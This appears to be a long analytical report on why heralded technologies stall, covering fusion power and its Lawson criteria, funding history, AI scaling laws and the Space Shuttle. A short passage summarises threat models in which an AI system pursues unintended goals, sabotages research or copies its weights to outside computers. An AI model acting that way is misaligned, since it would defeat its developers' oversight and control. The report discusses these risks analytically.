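# Why heralded technologies stall, and which of the barriers could hold back advanced AI

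## What it means for a technology to stall

A technology has stalled if experts or companies publicly forecast that it would arrive by a certain time and, long after that time, nobody had built it, few people could afford it, or few people used it. Physicists have worked since the 1950s on fusion power, which would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, but no power plant runs on it yet. The American telephone company AT&T began selling a video telephone service, the Picturephone, in 1970, but hardly anyone subscribed. Carmakers sell hydrogen cars that drive well, but in most places drivers have nowhere to refuel them. People say that all three "never came", although each failed in a different way.

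### Built, affordable, widely used

A technology reaches the public in three stages: someone builds a version that works, it becomes affordable to the people who would want it, and it comes into wide use. It can stall at any of these stages. Nobody has built a fusion power plant. Supersonic airliners flew for decades, but few passengers could pay the fares. Electric power worked and factories could afford it, but its benefits were slow to appear. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that electric dynamos made no visible difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. Electricity did eventually come into wide use in factories,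 so this was a delay rather than a stall, but an observer twenty years in would have had trouble telling which it was.

A technology moves through these stages by development, deployment and diffusion. Development is making a technology work at all, or work better, which includes making it cheaper. Deployment is putting a working technology to use outside the laboratory. Diffusion is the spread of a deployed technology through an economy.

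In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks roughly estimates how long each step takes. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though extra copies cost nothing, and a technology needs over fifty years of use at scale before it reshapes the world economy. These are rules of thumb based on cases Brooks chose. When a reader asked whether the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had thought so in all the earlier cases too. That is a good reason to be cautious about claims of a speedup, but it doesn't establish whether one is happening.

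Deployment does not automatically lead to diffusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to surveys in which a large share of promising company AI projects never reach full production. A pilot runs under controlled conditions, while a full rollout has to deal with old software, staff turnover and procurement rules. How widely a technology is used also depends on the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

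### Five causes

A barrier is a condition that has to be met before people can build a technology, afford it or use it widely. Most stalls happen because at least one of five such conditions isn't met.

A technology may stall because nobody knows how to make it work, or whether it is physically possible. More money then pays for more attempts, but doesn't guarantee that any of them will succeed.

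A technology may work but still stall because each unit costs more than most buyers will pay. This often happens when the price drop that forecasters expected never comes.

Safety rules and licensing can be barriers to a technology, even when they are wise, because they may forbid it or require tests so expensive or slow that builders give up.

A technology may lack the infrastructure it needs, such as filling stations, tracks or power lines. Investors wait to build it until there are users, who are themselves waiting for it to be built.

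A technology may also stall because too few people want it, even when they could have it. Some dislike it, and others already own something that does the job well enough.

From a distance these can look alike, since in every case few people end up with the product. Different observations separate them.

| Cause | What would point to it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved science | Well-funded teams in several countries miss the same technical target | A prototype that meets the target |
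| Costs that did not fall | A working product sells only to governments or the rich, and its unit cost stays flat as output grows | A cheap version that still does not sell |
| Safety rules and licensing | Builders go ahead where rules are light and stop where they are heavy | The same stall in countries without the rule |
| Missing infrastructure | Users cluster where the network exists | Few users even in towns with a full network |
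| Too little demand | People stop using it even when the price is low or nothing | Waiting lists, or brisk sales of a near equivalent |

One cause can also produce another. A licensing rule that adds five years of testing raises costs, and so does the air resistance that forces a supersonic airliner to have a narrow cabin with few seats. High cost is therefore the weakest of the five as a final explanation, and it is usually worth asking what made the technology expensive.

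### Sorting by outcome and sorting by cause

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), sorts failed inventions differently, into three groups. The first contains inventions that succeeded but turned out to do harm: leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT, and the chlorofluorocarbons that once cooled refrigerators and damaged the ozone layer. The second contains inventions that did not dominate their markets as people expected: airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight. The third contains inventions that nobody has delivered: travel through near-vacuum tubes (the "hyperloop"), cereal crops that fix their own nitrogen, and fusion.

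Each of these groups is defined by an outcome. The harmful inventions did not stall in the sense used here. Drivers across the world, for example, burned leaded petrol before governments phased it out. The grouping also suggests the wrong main reason for the phase-out. As Achintya Rao recounts in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, a review of the book, American regulators in the 1970s acted more to reduce smog than to protect anyone from lead.

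Fusion still poses problems of physics and engineering, while Smil's objections to the hyperloop include the approval of its route and the effect of kilometres of heavy pylons on farmland. Grouping both as undelivered inventions does not show what would have to change for either to arrive. This matters when reasoning from old failures to AI, because AI might share a cause of stalling with one technology in a group and have nothing in common with another.

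Judgments about whether a technology has stalled can also go out of date. Smil gave the self-driving car as an example of an inflated promise, noting that in 2022 no car was fully self-driving. Brooks, a sceptic of hype, has since ridden through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi, though it dropped him off in the wrong place. Waymo now holds a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in the city. Smil himself argues that nobody can judge an invention's eventual success from its early years. His examples are airships and supersonic airliners, which looked promising and then vanished, but the lesson applies equally to inventions that look hopeless at first.

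### Which barrier binds

Most stalled technologies face several barriers at once, and people tend to blame the one they already dislike. A stricter approach is to call a barrier binding only if removing it alone would have let the technology advance at that time.

In symbols, suppose a technology needs $n$ conditions, and let $C_i$ be 1 if condition $i$ holds and 0 if it does not. The technology advances only when $C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_n = 1$. Barrier $i$ binds when $C_i = 0$ and every other condition equals 1. It follows that if two conditions fail together, neither of them binds: lifting one leaves the product at zero. A campaigner who gets a law repealed may then find that nothing happens. (Real conditions come in degrees, so a rule can slow a technology without stopping it. The yes-or-no version is still the right place to start.)

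The definition needs the words "at that time" because a barrier can be binding at one date and not at another, as airships show. In *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* (American Affairs, 2023), a hostile review of Smil, Jon Askonas points out that the Hindenburg's builders designed it for helium, which does not burn. It flew on hydrogen because an American law of 1927 restricted the supply of helium. In 1937 it caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and newsreels showed the pictures everywhere. Without the law, the Hindenburg would probably not have burned, and airships might have carried passengers for some years more. Yet Askonas also grants that better aeroplane engines would have ended airship travel before long. So the law may well have been binding for airship travel in 1940, but it almost certainly was not in 1970.

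Nobody can rerun history without the helium law, so the evidence for such claims has to be indirect, and there are three main places to look for it.

Comparing countries with different rules is the closest thing to an experiment. If a technology stalls under strict licensing but thrives under light licensing, strict licensing probably held it back. If it stalls under both, something else did. But countries also differ in wages, fuel prices and much else, so comparing one pair proves little.

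Later successes can also help explain why a technology stalled. The online shops eToys and Pets.com failed, but Gwern observes in *Timing Technology* that their investors were right that Americans would spend a great deal of money online, as Amazon later showed. The shops therefore did not fail because nobody wanted to buy toys or dog food online. The likely cause is something that changed between the failure and the success, but usually many things changed, and identifying which one mattered takes further argument.

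The success of a close substitute can also show that demand exists. Enormous numbers of travellers who never boarded an airship bought aeroplane tickets, so people wanted to fly, and the airship's problem was its speed and running costs. This evidence needs careful interpretation, though, because a good substitute also meets that demand, leaving less for the original technology.

### Barriers that a decision can lift

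Some barriers are physical, and others come from money, law or taste. No vote or budget changes how much drag a wing meets at twice the speed of sound. But a legislature can repeal a rule in a session, a government can pay for a network of filling stations, and buyers can change their minds, though no single decision makes them do so. Forecasting whether barriers of money, law or taste will last therefore partly means predicting what people will choose.

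Smil and Askonas disagree mainly about how much of the record has physical causes and how much has social ones. Askonas attributes to Smil what he calls the physical theory of stagnation, according to which the great leaps of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries were a one-time gain and slow progress is normal. Crop yields, travel speeds and energy efficiency have improved by 1 to 2% a year, which multiplies them by about 1.6 to 2.7 over fifty years. Computing density has grown by around 35% a year over the same period. Askonas prefers the social theory, according to which bureaucracy, regulation and alarmed media coverage held back physically possible technologies, including nuclear power and supersonic flight.

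Askonas is right that choice played a large part in several of Smil's cases, but the review's title overstates the point. Supersonic airliners faced both political opposition and aerodynamic drag, and more political support would not have reduced the drag. Fusion is even harder to explain with the social theory. Research on it cost $200 billion between 1950 and 2020, according to Smil's figures as Askonas reports them. For fusion, Smil's conclusion that perseverance and plentiful money do not guarantee success when a problem is hard enough seems safer.

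When a technology stalls on unsolved science, the obstacle may be a law of nature, which is permanent, or ignorance of how to do something nature allows, which can end suddenly. Researchers often cannot tell which they are facing while the work is going on.

### Advanced AI, and why the stage matters

Advanced AI means AI that can do most of people's cognitive work at expert level, largely unaided. A system qualifies if it can do the work, even if nobody uses it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, likewise told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Its milestone, high-level machine intelligence, is more demanding because it requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It therefore includes affordability in the built stage, while the definition used here leaves affordability as a separate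 stage. The standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which requires less expertise and is based on abilities that psychologists can test rather than on jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor identify a weakness in any definition that mentions work. As machines take over tasks, people move to other tasks, and the definition then requires machines to do those too. Limiting the definition to the work people do today avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover jobs that do not exist yet.

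The stage at which AI might stall matters because different dangers depend on AI reaching different stages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that depends on diffusion. The paper argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human participation. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of GDP. If AI replaces people as workers and decision-makers, those institutions lose a reason to serve them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. This process requires very wide use of AI but no sudden takeover, so it would not start if hospitals, ministries and law firms never adopted AI on a large scale.

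Other dangers need only a laboratory that builds a powerful system and runs it. The evaluation group METR lists several in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Employees could misuse it in secret. The system itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Theft does not even require that anyone use the model, since the weights only have to exist. (Crime by outside customers falls in between: it needs deployment, but a handful of customers is enough.)

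AI companies call their own use of a model "internal deployment". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. In this report, such use comes before deployment because the system has not left the laboratory, but it can still have important effects. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, and that some can change experimental code or start training runs. Internal systems can also speed up the development of the next system, and so affect what the public later receives.

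According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies already typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest that the gap between internal use and public release could widen. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected public release.

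Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in the laboratory has little bearing on its effects. This is persuasive for a faulty diagnostic tool, which harms nobody until a hospital installs it. It is much less persuasive for stolen model weights, or for a system that already has free access to its developer's computers. Slow adoption would delay the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would not reduce the other two risks.

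## Physical limits and unsolved science: fusion power and AI

Unsolved science can stop a technology earlier than any other barrier, before anyone has a working version to price, license or sell. The term covers three situations: a law of nature may forbid what people want, it may be physically possible but nobody has found a method, or researchers may have a method that engineers have not yet turned into a dependable machine. Funding cannot overcome a law of nature, but it usually brings progress on engineering problems, if slowly.

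The nuclear-powered aircraft ran into a physical limit, the weight of the shielding needed to protect its crew. From 1946 to 1961 the American military worked on a bomber that could fly for days on reactor power. The manufacturer Convair flew a converted bomber with a running reactor on board, though conventional engines powered the plane. Radiation weakens exponentially as it passes through a shield, $I = I_0 e^{-\mu x}$, where $x$ is the thickness and $\mu$ depends on the material, so each tenfold reduction requires another layer of the same thickness. For a reactor's high-energy gamma rays, each such layer weighs about half a tonne per square metre. This weight varies little between lead, steel and water, because the reduction depends mainly on the shield's mass. A millionfold reduction therefore takes about three tonnes per square metre, and neutrons need additional shielding.

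President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme after it had cost about $1 billion. The only strict physical limit was that a shield able to protect the crew from radiation had to be heavy, and an aircraft without a crew could have done without most of that weight. Claims that something is physically impossible often concern a combination of requirements like this one, so it is useful to check whether one of them could be dropped.

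### Density, temperature and time

No law of nature forbids fusion, which powers the Sun and hydrogen bombs. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei merge, they produce a neutron, which carries away four-fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which has an electric charge and can stay behind to heat the remaining fuel. Nuclei repel each other, so they merge only if they collide very fast. That requires a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons.

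The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what such a plasma must achieve by balancing the energy gained against the energy lost. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains the calculation in detail. The balance depends on the density $n$ (nuclei per cubic metre), the temperature $T$, and the energy confinement time $\tau_E$, which is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which heat leaks away.

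Fusion releases energy at a rate of $n^2 \langle\sigma v\rangle \varepsilon_F / 4$ per cubic metre, where $n$ is the plasma's density, $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ expresses how readily the nuclei react at a given temperature, and $\varepsilon_F$ is the energy of one reaction. About a fifth of this energy, the fraction $f_c$, stays in the plasma with the helium. The electrons radiate energy away at a rate of $C_B n^2 \sqrt{T}$, where $C_B$ is a constant and $T$ is the temperature. Both the heating and the radiation are proportional to $n^2$, so density cancels out. If the plasma loses heat in no other way, it can keep itself hot only above 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 50 million degrees Celsius, whatever its density.

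Real plasmas also leak heat, at a rate of $3nT/\tau_E$. Let outside heating supply part of what they lose, and let $Q$ be the fusion power divided by the heating power that the fuel absorbs. Setting gains equal to losses and rearranging gives

$$n\tau_E = \frac{3T}{(f_c + 1/Q)\,\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon_F/4 \;-\; C_B\sqrt{T}}$$

Density and confinement time appear only as a product, so designers can trade one for the other. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel ringed by strong magnets, holds a very thin plasma for seconds. A laser facility crushes a pellet to enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. The other side of the equation depends on temperature. Between 4 and 10 keV, $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ rises nearly twentyfold while the radiation term rises by only 60%. Much above 30 keV, the advantage of a higher temperature fades, because heating the fuel further takes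 more energy than the extra reactions return.

Physicists often multiply all three quantities into a single score, the triple product $nT\tau_E$. This is convenient for charting progress, but Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that it can mislead. They prefer the plural "Lawson criteria" because temperature is a separate requirement. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' MagLIF experiment reached a triple product above $10^{21}$ keV s/m³, which would be about enough to break even at 20 keV, but its fuel was at 2.6 keV. The company General Fusion compressed a plasma until its density had risen nearly two-hundredfold. The compression took 139 microseconds and the electrons lost their heat in about 50, so the ions warmed only from 0.600 to 0.629 keV. The ST40 tokamak reached a respectable 9.6 keV, but it held its heat for just 12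 milliseconds, and its triple product was more than a hundred times too low.

### Two kinds of gain

Whether fusion is "producing more energy than it used", as news reports put it, depends on what counts as used. Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the plasma or, with lasers, to the target. Wall-plug gain is the same fusion energy divided by the electricity drawn from the grid.

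In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, achieved a scientific gain of 1.5, the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment. This means the shot released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the laser delivered to the target. It also released about 10 times the energy that the fuel capsule absorbed, which was around 250 kilojoules. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* reported that the fusion energy was 1% of the 300 megajoules of electricity that the laser needs.

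NIF has improved since. On 7 April 2025 it released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a scientific gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF. An earlier test of the same target design had a gain of 2.4. The laboratory credits the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse, which are engineering improvements to a method that already worked. But the record shot still released only about 3% as much energy as the facility drew in electricity, and released it as heat. The shots also damage the optics, which forced a temporary limit on laser energy, according to *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), the director's report to users.

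Tokamaks have not got this far. The highest scientific gain in any tokamak is still about 0.6, which the Joint European Torus (JET) in England achieved in 1997. JET reached 0.33 in 2021 and 0.37 in 2023, in campaigns that broke the record for total fusion energy, but its operators were not trying for high gain. By Kaufman's count in *‘It’ll take more’*, governments have built more than 150 tokamaks since the 1960s, and none has shown a net gain.

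Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical fusion power needs a scientific gain of roughly 20 from magnetic machines and 100 from lasers. Lasers need more because they waste more electricity. NIF's laser, a design from the 1990s, is only about 0.5% efficient, according to Physics World. With that laser, even a target gain of 100 would return only half the energy drawn, so a power plant would need a much more efficient laser as well as better targets. The laser would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF's fires about once a day.

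### SPARC, ARC and ITER

Two tokamaks under construction should show whether magnets can do what NIF did with lasers. ITER, which 35 nations are building in southern France, aims for 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. It may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run and will generate none. The builders originally planned to make plasma in 2018, then postponed it to 2025. They now expect deuterium-only fusion in 2035, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) recounts. Assembly has recently sped up. In late November 2026 crews lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor vessel into place, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites an estimate that the work is about six months ahead of the latest schedule.

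The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) has a faster schedule. Its demonstration machine, SPARC, was about 80% complete in mid-2026. CFS expects to finish it in early to mid-2027 and show net gain around then, and designed it for a gain above 10. The company plans to follow SPARC with a commercial plant in Virginia, ARC, which would supply about 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). CFS has raised a total of $4 billion, but Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* notes that the latest $1 billion will not pay for all of ARC.

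SPARC can be much smaller than ITER because its magnets are stronger. The plasma pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises roughly with the square of the field, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field allows about sixteen times the power from the same volume. The magnets use superconductors that work at higher temperatures than the older kind. Shankland, who works for CFS, the company building SPARC, writes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) that outside reviewers doubted only whether anyone could build these magnets, and that CFS has since tested 13 of the main ones. The tests don't show that the plasma will behave as expected, but they do resolve what had been the main doubt about SPARC.

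A scientific gain of 10 would not be enough for a power plant, which must also convert the heat to electricity, refuel the plasma and remove the spent helium, all while neutrons bombard the walls. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history for the US Congress, Rowberg (2000) expected these problems to be about as hard as the underlying science.

### Did fusion only lack money?

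Many fusion researchers also blame the delay on governments, which they say never funded the programme that would have worked. Their best evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which set out five levels of funding, called Logics, and gave a date for fusion power under each.

| Funding level | Pace | First demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (in 1978 dollars) |
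|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at a fixed level of effort | Possibly never | No total given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, one project after another | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III (reference case) | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Speeding up the programme lowers its total cost, except in the last step to the fastest schedule. Laboratories cost money every year they stay open, so a programme that finishes twelve years earlier saves twelve years of running costs. By the planners' figures, Congress had little to gain by going slowly, provided that the physics worked out.

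Congress still funded the programme slowly. Rowberg's table of yearly funding adds up to about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars for 1978 to 1998, or 29% of what Logic III required. The shortfall grew from 1978, when the programme received $325 million against a planned $410 million, to 1995, when it received about $170 million against a planned total of just over $1 billion. After the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, the United States built none of the larger machines that were to lead up to the demonstration reactor. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, argues that if the government had built one of them, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition, the point at which a plasma heats itself with no outside help, by 2004. Dean is not a neutral source, since he chaired the 1976 planning and later ran an association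 that promotes fusion, but he may be right.

The comparison does show that the 1998 date was not a failed forecast, because the planners made it conditional on money that never came. What happened resembles Logic I, the case in which they warned that a practical reactor might never appear. People who joke that fusion is always thirty years away tend to leave this out.

Nobody tested whether the money would have worked, and there are reasons for doubt. Congress did pay for the Princeton reactor, but Rowberg records that its scientific demonstrations were repeatedly delayed. The American programme was also only about a third of the world's effort in 1976, measured in working years. By 2000 the Japanese and European programmes were each considerably larger than the American one, and they did not reach a net energy gain either. ITER has had large budgets and has still fallen far behind schedule,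 though perhaps more because of manufacturing and management problems than physics.

NIF is the nearest thing to a test of the theory that fusion stalled for lack of money. The American weapons programme pays for laser fusion, and Dean notes that its budgets fared considerably better than those of magnetic fusion. In 2004 NIF's builders hoped to ignite a fuel capsule around 2010. Steady funding got them there, but about twelve years late, because the capsules behaved worse than the computer models had predicted.

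Lack of money was a binding barrier in the strict sense only if every other condition already held, and in 1976 nobody knew whether a plasma would stay stable at the required pressure and temperature. Money was probably necessary but may not have been sufficient. Even if SPARC works, it won't settle the argument, because it will have had both generous private funding and superconductors that physicists discovered only in 1986, and its success won't show how much each contributed.

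### What the brain proves about AI

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and people with such brains discovered calculus and designed the tokamak. So no law of nature forbids general intelligence in a physical object with a modest power supply. (A philosopher who thinks that minds need something beyond computation can accept this and still doubt that a computer could have one. But the definition of advanced AI concerns work done, not inner experience, and computers have been taking over one kind of intellectual work after another.)

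The brain is weaker proof that AI can succeed than it may seem, as the history of fusion shows. The Sun shows that fusion is possible, but it confines its plasma with the gravity of its enormous mass, which engineers can't copy. It also produces little power for its size, under 300 watts per cubic metre at its centre. Physicists therefore had to find a different method. The brain likewise shows that some arrangement of matter can think, after hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a long childhood. It doesn't show that the networks AI companies train today will be able to.

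Computer chips are far less energy-efficient than the brain, but this is not in itself an obstacle to matching its computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, with plausible estimates ranging from a hundredth of that to a hundred times more. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second while drawing 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power.

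Physics sets a minimum energy for computing. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT\ln 2$, or about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ here is the absolute temperature. The H100 uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. The figures aren't directly comparable because one operation handles many bits and signals must also travel along wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu allowed for this in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) and estimated that ordinary silicon chips could still become about 200 times as efficient. The physics of computing therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement, though getting enough chips and power stations is an infrastructure problem.

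### Diminishing returns

If anything in the science blocks advanced AI, then, it is a missing method. The case for expecting trouble begins with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

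$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it trains on. $A$ and $B$ are constants. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The paper's estimates were about 0.34 for $\alpha$ and about 0.28 for $\beta$.

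With exponents that small, returns diminish quickly. Halving the second term takes $2^{1/0.34}$, or nearly 8, times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. Computation grows with the product of the two, so halving the avoidable loss takes roughly 90 times as much computing. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got exponents that lower this to about 50 times, but even at that rate nobody can afford many halvings.

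The argument has two weaknesses. First, a small reduction in loss may bring a large gain in ability, such as the difference between a proof that fails at one step and a proof that holds. Second, the formula applies to a fixed training method, and researchers keep improving their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which would make up a factor of 90 in two and a half years. Jared Kaplan, who led the first major paper on scaling laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. However, better algorithms come from research, and a scaling law does not guarantee that researchers will keep finding them.

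Text is running short too. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated the usable stock of public human writing at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly escaped this limit through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. A program can generate unlimited problems for this purpose, but only in fields where it can also check the answers, such as mathematics and much of programming. Judging a legal strategy or a plan for running a school takes more work, so if a shortage of data holds AI back, it will probably do so more in fields like these.

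In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Researchers who doubt that current approaches are enough usually name specific abilities that AI systems lack. One is learning from few examples. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of twelve or thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Another is learning on the job. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, a score of zero for storing long-term memories. A third is staying on course through long tasks.

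That is a serious body of opinion, but the question was narrow. Besides scaling up the approaches of early 2025, developers have added much more reinforcement learning and external memory, and they let models work for days with tools. It is hard to say whether those additions supply the missing abilities or only work around their absence. A model that keeps good notes may not need to remember much for many jobs, but notes are probably a poor substitute in jobs that depend on slowly acquired judgment.

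### Has progress stalled?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes several paths to 2030. In one, progress stalls, and systems in 2030 are roughly as capable as the best systems were when the panel was writing. Possible causes include shortages of data or energy. This scenario was reasonable to include, but most of a year later, the evidence indicates that no such stall has begun.

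Mathematics provides the clearest evidence, because proofs are either right or wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run with an Anthropic model. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, was also proved with AI that month. Present methods may have other limits, but they can find arguments that no person had found.

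METR published a more direct measurement in November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to the company's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is nearly the opposite of a stall, but it concerns only one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

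The qualifier "well-specified" also matters, because automatic checking gives developers unlimited practice material for proofs and well-specified tasks. Someone who expects AI to stall on vaguer work can accept all these results and still expect that, though with less confidence than a year ago, because programming and research also include plenty of vague work.

Fast progress does not guarantee further progress. Rowberg writes that the fusion power tokamaks produced rose by a factor of nearly a trillion over about thirty years. Then the best gain stopped rising, and JET's 1997 figure is still the tokamak record. The next step needed a much bigger machine, which would not earn anyone money for decades.

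### Useful before the goal

Unlike fusion developers, AI developers can earn money before they reach their final goal. A tokamak with a gain of 0.6, or even 2, produces no electricity to sell, but a language model that can draft a letter is already worth paying for, even if it can't run a company. Falling prices bring in more users. Sales help to pay for the next model, and customers find faults that the laboratory missed. AI is therefore less likely to suffer a funding collapse like that of American fusion in the 1980s and 1990s, although investors still pay for a great deal that sales don't cover.

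Fusion itself offers some support for this. The weapons programme uses NIF's shots to study how nuclear warheads behave, and Brunton reports an experiment for modernising the stockpile among the past year's achievements. So the branch of fusion that was useful before producing any power kept its funding and reached a net gain first. One case is weak evidence, though, and lasers may simply have been the easier route to a single burst of energy.

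Each advance in AI can be useful without leading to reliable autonomy. A company could sell ever better assistants for decades and never learn how to build a system that works largely unaided. Reliable autonomy might then be to AI what net energy gain is to fusion, a threshold that none of the useful products reach.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time. For any given length of task, then, a modest change in reliability separates an agent that mostly fails from one that mostly succeeds. (The sum assumes that agents never notice their own mistakes, and by now they often do.)

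But an agent that often fails can be worth using. Suppose a task takes a person $h$ hours, instructing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $s$. If it fails, the person does the task. Delegating then takes $c + (1-s)h$ hours on average, which is less than $h$ whenever $s > c/h$. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and the model made progress on only about 9% of them. That rate was high enough to be useful because a computer can check a formal proof, which takes almost none of a person's time. If checking takes as long as doing the task, delegating saves no time even when the agent always succeeds.

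Each kind of work therefore has its own threshold, and AI has been crossing them one by one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These figures show no single threshold like ignition, which the whole plasma crosses at once.

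The last tasks AI takes over will be those where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, such as signing off a company's accounts or choosing treatment for a patient with several illnesses. Advanced AI has to do most cognitive work largely unaided, including many of these tasks. If the methods for them are still missing, unsolved science could keep AI a very capable but supervised assistant for years. The missing science is not stopping development at present, and AI developers, unlike the builders of tokamaks, can sell the assistant while they look for those methods.

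## Costs that did not fall: the Space Shuttle, cultivated meat and AI

New products are nearly always expensive at first, so anyone who expects one to spread is usually betting that its price will fall. The price of solar panels did fall. But the Space Shuttle flew for thirty years without becoming cheap, and cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, is still expensive.

### Wright's law

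In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. This relation is called Wright's law, or the experience curve:

$$c(y) \propto y^{-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one unit, $y$ is the total number of units made so far, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling $y$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-\alpha}$. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, so it equals $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$.

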